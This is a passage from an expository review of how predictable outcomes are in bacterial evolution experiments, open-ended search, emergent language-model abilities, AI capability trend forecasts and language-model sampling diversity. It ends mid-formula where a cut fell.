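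The ability to use citrate might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations that this population happened to have accumulated. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen bacteria from different periods and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, bacteria from every period should evolve the ability at about the same rate.

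The repeated runs did not all arrive at the same result. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, about as many as one flask in the experiment would produce in 46 years, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones sampled in the first 15,000 generations. In all, the researchers replayed evolution from 270 clones and obtained 17 new citrate users, which came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later.

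Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, looked for the causes in the genome. By generation 20,000, the population had split into three coexisting lineages. In the lineage where citrate use first evolved, 8 of the 37 clones tested evolved it again, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two. The mutation that finally produced the ability copied a stretch of DNA, which put a dormant gene for importing citrate next to a genetic switch that is active when oxygen is present.

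The new arrangement did little at first. When the researchers inserted one copy into a clone from the favourable lineage, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and they grew erratically. The experiment supplies fresh glucose every 24 hours, but the insertion still gave them a 1% advantage. With many copies, the same clone grew well on citrate, but the ancestor and clones from the other two lineages grew poorly.

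*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) connects the long delay to competition within the flask. The review by Blount and colleagues explains that the citrate mutation would have been slightly useful even to the ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were so much better that rare citrate users could not have competed. Adaptation to glucose then made the citrate mutation harmful. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, and by then large improvements on glucose had stopped sweeping through the population, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

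The ancestor's rate of evolving citrate use shows how a well-supported forecast can fail in a system that keeps changing. Researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, which implies a rate below about 3/(8.4 × 10¹²), or 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell, the limit they reported. This was a good estimate for the ancestor, but 20,000 generations later some descendants had a higher rate. There was no known warning sign, because the earlier mutations did not produce any trait that researchers knew how to screen for.

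The ability to use citrate evolves much more easily under other conditions. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* describes experiments in which citrate was the only source of carbon. Citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations, through the same class of mutation as in Lenski's flask. This doesn't refute the replays, which concerned bacteria living mainly on glucose, but it shows that the rate of one success in twelve runs applies to those bacteria in that environment, not to the evolution of citrate use in general.

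Replays can also overturn a plausible explanation. Bacteria that could not use citrate coexisted with those that could for more than 10,000 generations, then died out. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* describes a test of whether improved citrate users had driven them extinct. Researchers started 20 populations from a sample frozen at generation 40,000 and another 20 from generation 43,500, shortly before the extinction, and ran each for 500 generations. The bacteria that could not use citrate survived in all 40, so the cause was more likely a rare disturbance in the laboratory.

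### Which parts of the outcome repeat

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. They found that populations under the same conditions usually evolved in broadly the same direction. Populations tended to differ more in individual traits than in fitness, and more still in genes. Exceptions included an experiment in which five populations of algae responded to extra carbon dioxide in two starkly different ways. The reviewers chose the studies for their variety, so the survey does not show what percentage of evolutionary outcomes repeat.

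Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, describes a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Nobody can predict which mutation will occur next, but when animals, plants or yeasts evolve similar traits separately, the mutations responsible are often in the same genes. A forecaster can therefore sometimes predict the gene as well as the trait, but not the mutation.

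Biologists often explain these differences with an *adaptive landscape*, an imaginary map on which similar genomes are close together and height represents fitness. If the landscape has one smooth peak, selection takes every population there. If it has many peaks, populations can end up on different ones, and an early accident may decide which. Researchers mostly learn the shape of a landscape from the results of replays, so Blount and colleagues warn that using the landscape to explain those results risks being circular. For the same reason, an observer usually can't use a landscape to predict whether a new system will repeat itself.

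Organisms also change their surroundings, which can reshape the landscape. Lenski's experiment limits this by replacing 99% of the liquid every day. POET creates its obstacle courses as it goes, and its existing courses and walkers determine which new ones it accepts. Small differences between two runs could therefore lead to different problems as well as different solutions. This is a reason to expect open-ended systems to diverge more than the twelve flasks did, but it doesn't show by how much.

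### Reruns of software

Researchers can run cleaner replays in software, because they can copy a program's whole state and choose the random numbers that follow. In an experiment that Blount describes, Gabriel Yedid and Graham Bell (2002) evolved digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Organisms with no history evolved towards many different well-adapted end states that did not repeat, even in an extremely simple environment. As they accumulated history, they became more confined to particular end states.

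Blount concludes from this that when runs with a common ancestor agree, the ancestor's history may already have ruled out the alternatives. All twelve of Lenski's populations came from one clone, so their agreement doesn't show that a different bacterium would have evolved in the same way. Similarly, if reruns of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same frozen language model produced similar agents, that would be good evidence about another run with that model but much weaker evidence about a run with a different one.

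Agreement between systems with different histories is more informative. AlphaZero, for example, found the same popular chess openings as human players without studying their games. Chess has fixed rules and a clear way to win, which probably leaves few good openings to find. Programs can also share weaknesses, as the ring attacks on Go programs showed. Shared weaknesses help both forecasters and attackers, because a flaw in one program suggests that others may have it too.

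Broad outcomes may not repeat either. Self-copying programs took over the soup in only 40% of runs, so someone who watched a single run could easily have concluded that they always or never take over.

### The forked-run experiment

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed applying this method to open-ended search. Researchers would run a search for a fixed time, then fork it into independent copies with different random seeds and measure how far the copies diverge. The copies share the same history up to the fork, so any differences between them come from chance after that point. They note that Taylor and Hallam (1998) and Wagenaar and Adami (2004) had already studied chance and contingency in evolutionary algorithms, but not in recent open-ended systems or with safety in mind. Wagenaar and Adami moved populations of digital organisms from an environment they had adapted to into a new one, and found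 that history mattered less when the two environments were very different.

Forking a run at several times would show when an outcome becomes likely. In the POET run described earlier, an upright walker returned to the flat course at iteration 1,175 and replaced a crouching one. Suppose researchers had made 100 forks of that run at the start and another 100 at iteration 1,000. If an upright walker took over the flat course in 20 of the early forks and 90 of the later ones, something in the first 1,000 iterations must have made that outcome more likely. The researchers could then look for the cause, as Blount and colleagues did with the citrate users.

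Ecoffet and colleagues proposed this as a project for others and reported no runs of their own. The 1,000 runs of the soup were enough to estimate a success rate reliably, but each began from its own random programs, so they could not show at what point in a run success became likely. Biologists have done a large-scale version of the forked experiment with the 270 frozen clones.

The number of forks limits what researchers can learn. With 20 forks, there is a 36% chance of missing an outcome that has a 5% probability in each. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100 outcome, researchers need about 300 forks. Each fork uses as much computing power as continuing the original run for the same time. Researchers can therefore run the fewest forks of the systems that need the most computing power, although rare outcomes may matter most in those systems.

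Forks also show only what happens while they run. If researchers had revived bacteria from generation 10,000 and watched them for another 5,000 generations, they would probably have seen no citrate users, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the population could never produce any.

Researchers must also decide what to compare, since forks may have nearly identical scores but little code in common. For safety, it may be most useful to compare what the agents come to pursue. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how inevitable it was that evolution would produce agents with moral values similar to ours. Nobody knows whether agents' incentives are as repeatable as fitness or as dependent on past accidents as citrate use. The bacterial experiments can't answer this, but forks of a software system could.

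Forks with identical settings measure how predictable a system is, but not whether anyone can steer it. To test whether they can, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest varying the selection pressures and the environment over many runs to find settings that reliably change the broad outcome. In the citrate experiments, the available carbon source was such a setting. When glucose was available, one population in twelve began using citrate, after about 31,000 generations, whereas bacteria acquired the ability within 100 generations when citrate was the only carbon source.

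## Smooth averages and sudden changes in capability

All twelve populations in Lenski's experiment became fitter by similar amounts, and nobody could have predicted from their fitness that one of them would begin to eat citrate. AI developers plot similar measures, such as a rating, an average error or a benchmark score, against training time or computing power and extend the line. A forecast made this way can be accurate about the measure and still fail to predict the arrival of a particular ability, such as breaking into a computer network.

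### Sudden strategies in self-play

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used self-play to train simulated agents at hide-and-seek. Each game had up to three hiders and three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders received +1 whenever all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The rewards did not depend on touching boxes or ramps.

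| Games played so far | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
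| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

Baker and colleagues expected the ramp defence to be the last new strategy, and the two later ones surprised them. If they had stopped at 300 million games, they would have seen no new strategy in the last 190 million. Seekers could ride boxes because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground. Someone could have found this at the start by examining the simulator's rules, but not by extending a graph of the rewards.

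The rewards were a poor measure of skill because one team's gain was the other's loss, so they showed which team was ahead, not how good either had become. The hiders' reward kept falling even after the hiders learned to lock every box, probably because small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues tracked the changes by measuring how far the agents moved the boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

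A rating avoids part of this problem, because it compares a program with its own earlier versions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared AlphaZero's strength with its knowledge during a training run of a million steps. They gave its network positions from human games and tested whether a simple formula could detect chess concepts in the network's internal activity, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. Many concepts became easier to detect from about 32,000 steps onwards. The network also changed its opening moves quickly. At first it gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, but it adopted the popular move 1. e4 within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training.

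McGrath and colleagues also played versions of AlphaZero against each other. In games from sharp, tactical openings, the version at 64,000 steps was about 365 rating points stronger than the version at 32,000, and the version at 128,000 was about 152 points stronger than the one at 64,000. These differences predict results but don't show what the program had learned. To find out, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, looked through 100 games from each pairing. He thought the first gain came mainly from a better understanding of king safety, and the second from judging more accurately which attacks would succeed.

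A second training run developed the concepts in much the same way, so one run was useful for predicting what another would learn and when. It was less useful for predicting particular moves. In one well-known opening, two of four runs chose the same reply nearly 90% of the time, and the other two chose a different reply about as often. McGrath and colleagues also warn that the timing depends on the settings. Changing how often the program updated the network that plays its training games would have changed when the burst of opening knowledge came.

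### Language models and the choice of metric

Most of the debate about sudden abilities concerns language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does this on average. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes how reliably the loss falls as developers increase model size, data and computing power together. On logarithmic axes, the points lie on a straight line over several orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

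Particular abilities improved much less smoothly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network, got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a single day. A model's loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and addition is a tiny part of that text.

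In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and conclude that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. PaLM, a later model with a similar design and 540 billion parameters, did better than chance. Wei and colleagues add that the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed, since a smaller model with better training data may acquire it too.

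Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
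|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model's accuracy on each token improves steadily from one row to the next, but its score jumps from poor to excellent. Small tests make the jump look even more sudden. At *p* = 0.5 the model gets all ten tokens right about once in 1,000 attempts, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in capability came from how they were measured, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted how many tokens needed correcting instead of how many answers were perfect, the jumps turned into smooth improvements. When they kept the strict scoring but used more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a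 large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods that give no credit for nearly right answers.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They found that on six tasks the loss improved with model size while the scores stayed close to chance. But they couldn't use the loss to predict the size at which the scores would jump.

Other researchers think the gentler scores measure the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that partial credit can hide a large error, since one wrong digit can make a sum wrong by thousands. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the use of the Brier score on multiple-choice tests, because the score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose each question has four options and the correct ones are evenly spread.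 A model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options, while a model that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, and lower is better. The paper also argues that abilities appear once a model's loss falls below a certain level, even under continuous scores.

The strict score is often the useful one, because a person who needs a sum needs every digit to be correct. For forecasting, whether the jump is "real" matters less than whether anyone could have calculated it beforehand. If Schaeffer and colleagues' model is right, a forecaster who can extend the trend in *p* can also calculate when the strict score will reach 50%, which for ten tokens is at *p* ≈ 0.93.

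This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues accept is false. Suppose a model gets every token right in four problems out of five and every token wrong in the fifth. Its average token accuracy is 80%, and it also gets 80% of whole answers right, compared with 11% if its mistakes were independent. A forecaster who knows only the average can't tell whether the mistakes are independent or clustered like this.

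### One size of model, many results

Most graphs of emergence show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit ones. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped.

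Suppose the chance of success is 20% at one model size, 40% at the next, then 60% and 80%. A researcher who trains one model at each size sees only successes and failures, and may decide that there is a threshold wherever the first success happens to fall. Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold. No model succeeded below a certain size, and some succeeded once they reached it. That size was much smaller than the one at which most models succeeded.

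The two groups also remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, which counts against Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation for these tasks. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last layers 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies failed to answer in the required format. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at about chance level or better. A model three times as large succeeded consistently at 10%.

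*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on when abilities appear during training. The study used five sizes of language model, with ten copies of each, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The ability to do a task appeared abruptly and at a different time in each copy, though earlier on average in larger models. Some copies of the smaller models never acquired it.

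They traced the change to the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it uses when predicting the next one. When they copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it, the earlier model showed most of the ability. This is good evidence about the cause, but the patterns don't provide an early warning because they appeared at the same time as the ability. The largest model had only 410 million parameters, so it is unclear whether more complicated abilities arise in the same way.

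*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and the shift in word distribution, changed abruptly at the same point in training while the loss curve stayed smooth. These measures all describe one model, so their agreement may reflect a single change, and a change in the statistics of the model's text doesn't necessarily mean it gained a new ability.

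According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in capability are and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, is more pessimistic and holds that scaling laws fitted to small models offer limited insight into large ones.

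### How trend forecasts have fared

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

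*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have been growing faster since 2024. It estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Ten months later, a seven-month doubling time would give about five hours, and a four-month doubling time about ten. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours. The faster trend came closer, but METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the result rules out very little. METR had also changed its set of tasks between the two estimates.

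The estimated doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. In January, METR (2026) gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates fell between these two. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months. Over a year, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 39 hours with a seven-month doubling time, 96 hours with four months and 206 hours with 89 days.

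METR also considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because the best models solve too many of the hardest ones. Lee concludes that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

Measured progress also depends on the success rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% success, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At 80% success its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that 50% is too low to show reliable performance. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks are unlike real work, since a computer can score them all automatically and few of them include penalties for mistakes.

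Marcus's point is a good one for an employer, who has to clean up after failures, but it is much weaker for an attacker who can try repeatedly without being caught. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success, so a 50% horizon may even understate the danger.

Benchmark scores can rise much faster than a time horizon. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a comparable score of 62.7% in September. In a task with ten independent steps, the same rise would require the success rate for each step to go from about 59% to 95%. A score near zero is a bad starting point for a forecast because it doesn't show how quickly the steps are improving. The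 foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, and it scored 99.9%.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's graph greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that its models completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

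METR reported evidence of faster progress in November. Its study of Anthropic's internal data, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

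Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If METR is right about the cause, past trends are a weaker guide to future progress, because the speed of progress now depends partly on what the models can do. Naam could still be right about ordinary research work, since METR warns that its figure comes from tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

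### Forecasting one dangerous ability

An average is most useful when researchers can connect it to the ability they are worried about. Suppose a network break-in takes ten steps, and evaluators test a model on each step separately as well as on the whole attack. If the model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it will complete about one attack in nine. If the trend suggests that its successor will succeed at each step 93% of the time, the evaluators can expect it to complete about half. They would have this warning even if the current model had failed every time in a small test of the whole attack. The forecast assumes that failures at different steps are independent and that the successor will attack in the same way.

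The forecast is weaker if the ability depends on something that a model either learns or doesn't. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that researchers could then forecast only the chance that a new model will have the ability. Estimating that chance takes many training runs, which nobody can afford for the largest models. A developer who trains one of these models therefore has to test it for the ability, whatever its average score.

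Testing a model at the end of training can also miss abilities that people draw out later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when users asked them to work step by step. A graph of training progress would not have shown this improvement. A forecast of what a model can do has to specify the users' prompts, tools and number of attempts, and a developer can't know all of these in advance once other people can use the model.

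An average is least informative about abilities that nobody has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues point out that whole areas of a model's competence may remain unknown until someone happens to enter the right input. Baker and colleagues proposed testing hide-and-seek agents for specific skills, such as remembering hidden objects, navigating and building, because watching the agents would become impractical as their worlds grew. Such tests can detect skills that the researchers have listed, but the list would probably not have included riding on boxes, which Baker and colleagues didn't know was possible until the seekers did it.

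## Variety and reliability when sampling from a generative model

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Users often want the answers to be both varied and good, and these aims conflict much as creativity and control do in open-ended systems. The conflict is easier to measure in a language model, because researchers can adjust how varied the answers are with one number and repeat a prompt thousands of times.

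### How a model picks the next token

For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a score called a *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The program draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. *T* is the *temperature*. A low temperature widens the gaps between the logits, so the top token comes up more often, and a high temperature narrows them. Suppose the vocabulary contains only the tokens A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

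| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.47 bits |

The entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. Its maximum for three tokens is 1.58 bits, when all three are equally likely.

Most programs also remove improbable tokens before drawing. *Top-k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens. *Nucleus* sampling, also called *top-p*, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *Min-p* sampling, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Turning Up the Heat*, drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the example at temperature 1, nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 drops C, because A and B together have a probability of 0.91. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps C, because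 the cutoff is 0.067. At temperature 0.5 the cutoff rises to 0.087, and min-p also drops C.

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At temperature 1, their model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 this falls to 34.4%, and nucleus sampling raises it only to 38.2%. Min-p keeps only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%.

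### What variety costs

Suppose that C is always a mistake, A and B are always acceptable, and the model writes 20 tokens with the same logits each time. There are 2²⁰ (about a million) texts without a mistake. The last column below gives the effective number of these that the model produces, which is the number of equally likely texts that would have the same entropy.

| Temperature | Chance of no mistake in 20 tokens | Effective number of correct texts |
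|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 1,500 |
| 1 | 15% | 114,000 |
| 2 | 1.6% | 572,000 |

Real models show the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small model, on school maths problems. Without any filtering, it got 29.6% right at temperature 0.7, 17.5% at temperature 1 and none at 1.5.

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 language models to find out why raising the temperature works badly. In a typical next-token distribution, a few tokens have nearly all the probability, and the long tail contains both good and bad continuations. Each bad token is improbable, but there are so many that a higher temperature moves much of the probability to them.

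They also prove that the loss of variety compounds with the length of the text. They assume that the acceptable tokens rank first and that each token has a fixed fraction of the probability of the one above it. For mistakes to be very rare, that fraction has to be tiny, so the top token gets nearly all the probability. Where two tokens are acceptable, the model then effectively uses only one. As the chance of a mistake approaches zero, the share of acceptable texts that the model effectively covers at least halves at every point where more than one token is acceptable. After ten such points, it covers at most about one in 1,000.

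A filter can help only if the acceptable tokens rank above the others. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to name a random US state, the model produced every state without mistakes if the filter was given the number of acceptable tokens at each step, but not their identities. The model had therefore ranked the right tokens first, and the usual filters cut the list in the wrong place. In story writing, acceptable and unacceptable tokens were mixed together in the ranking, so no cutoff could separate them.

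### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. At temperature 1.5, Mistral 7B got 18.4% of maths problems right with min-p and 0.7% with nucleus sampling. They also reported that human raters preferred text from min-p.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed this evidence in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and found that the human study had left out a third of the scores it collected, all for plain temperature sampling. They then made 12 comparisons of min-p with the two other methods, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the 5% level. But 12 independent tests at that level have a 46% chance of at least one false positive, and after a correction for this, only one comparison remained significant. Nguyen and colleagues responded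 with a second human study, in which min-p beat the other methods only at settings where its own scores were below its best.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested nine model families and sizes on the maths problems, trying the same number of settings for each sampling method. Min-p did about as well as the others. This is compatible with the results of Nguyen and colleagues, who compared methods at the same temperature, because Schaeffer and colleagues compared each method at its best temperature. Even in Nguyen and colleagues' results, nucleus sampling at temperature 0.7 had the highest maths score, 36.1%, compared with 35.2% for min-p. Min-p makes high temperatures less damaging, but the evidence doesn't show that it gives users a better combination of quality and variety than they could get by lowering the temperature.

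### How later training reduces variety

Developers first train a *base model* to predict huge amounts of text. They then adjust it with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns from example answers, and *preference training*, in which it learns to produce answers that raters prefer.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, whose developers publish the intermediate versions. It compares 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks, by how much they differ in meaning. One line of models learned from reasoning written by two other models. It lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. A second line learned from a wider range of sources and lost 38% and then 23%. The two lines ended with 38% and 34% of the original variety. Preference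 training is therefore one cause of the loss, and how much it removes depends on how much variety the earlier training has left.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. Reduced variety among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on a set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Both lines of models wrote much more uniform stories than the base model, but a language model judge preferred their stories in over 97% of comparisons.

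Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the loss to raters' taste for familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters tended to rate the answer that a base model considered more probable as more helpful. If several answers are equally good, they show that training on such ratings changes an answer's probability from *p* to something proportional to

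*p*^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

α is the strength of the raters' bias, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its original probabilities. If the two are equal, γ is 2. In the three-token example, this changes the probabilities from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the same result as halving the temperature.

The evidence for the bias is weaker than the mathematical argument for it, because the more probable of two equally correct answers may also be better, for example by being clearer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for a rival explanation, that the loss of variety follows naturally from training a model to maximise its average reward.

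### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They used software to score how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with scores near 1 for the most similar. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page. The models' metaphors for time appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

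Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the interpretation in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original comparison was with answers to unrelated questions, which are bound to differ. They instead paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, and 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so a smaller effect remains. Neither team collected a usable set of human answers, so nobody knows whether people, who have long used the metaphor "time is a river", would have been more varied.

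The critique also found more than two clusters. In a new set of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and others compared it to pickpockets, glaciers or calligraphers. An observer could therefore have predicted the main idea of about four in five answers, but not their wording.

The rarer ideas suggest that a different prompt might bring out more variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling imagery, or for something most models would not write, reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

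Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and a probability for each, with prompts such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. The base version of a 70-billion-parameter model scored 45.4% for diversity on poems. After preference training, the model scored 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

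Much of this gain may come from asking for several answers at once. On a scale of 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 for ordinary prompts, 2.93 for a request for a list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. For stories, the list did no better than ordinary prompts, while verbalized sampling scored 3.06 against 2.76 and 2.74 for the other two. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave the most diverse set.

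### Which text, and whether it is acceptable

A user who calls a language model unpredictable may mean that nobody knows which text it will write, or that nobody knows whether the text will be any good. A model can be unpredictable in one sense but not the other. At a temperature close to zero, it nearly always writes the same text for a given prompt, but that text may be wrong. At a high temperature, a model asked for random digits may write a different but acceptable string each time.

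Anyone who can see the logits can calculate the exact probability of every possible next token at any temperature, and the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the text AAB has a probability of 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.24, or about 0.11.

The probability that a model writes an acceptable text is the sum of the probabilities of every acceptable text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues could calculate this exactly for strings of up to four digits because there are only 10,000 of them. There are far too many possible stories to do the same, so the probability is usually estimated from a sample. If 200 out of 1,000 answers to a prompt are acceptable, the true rate is probably between 17.5% and 22.5%, however many texts the model could have written.

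This is a good forecast for that prompt at that temperature, but it is of little use for other prompts. Like a small number of forked runs, it can also miss rare failures.

### Generating widely and checking strictly

The trade-off is much less severe when something can check each answer. If each draw has a probability *s* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent draws is

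1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

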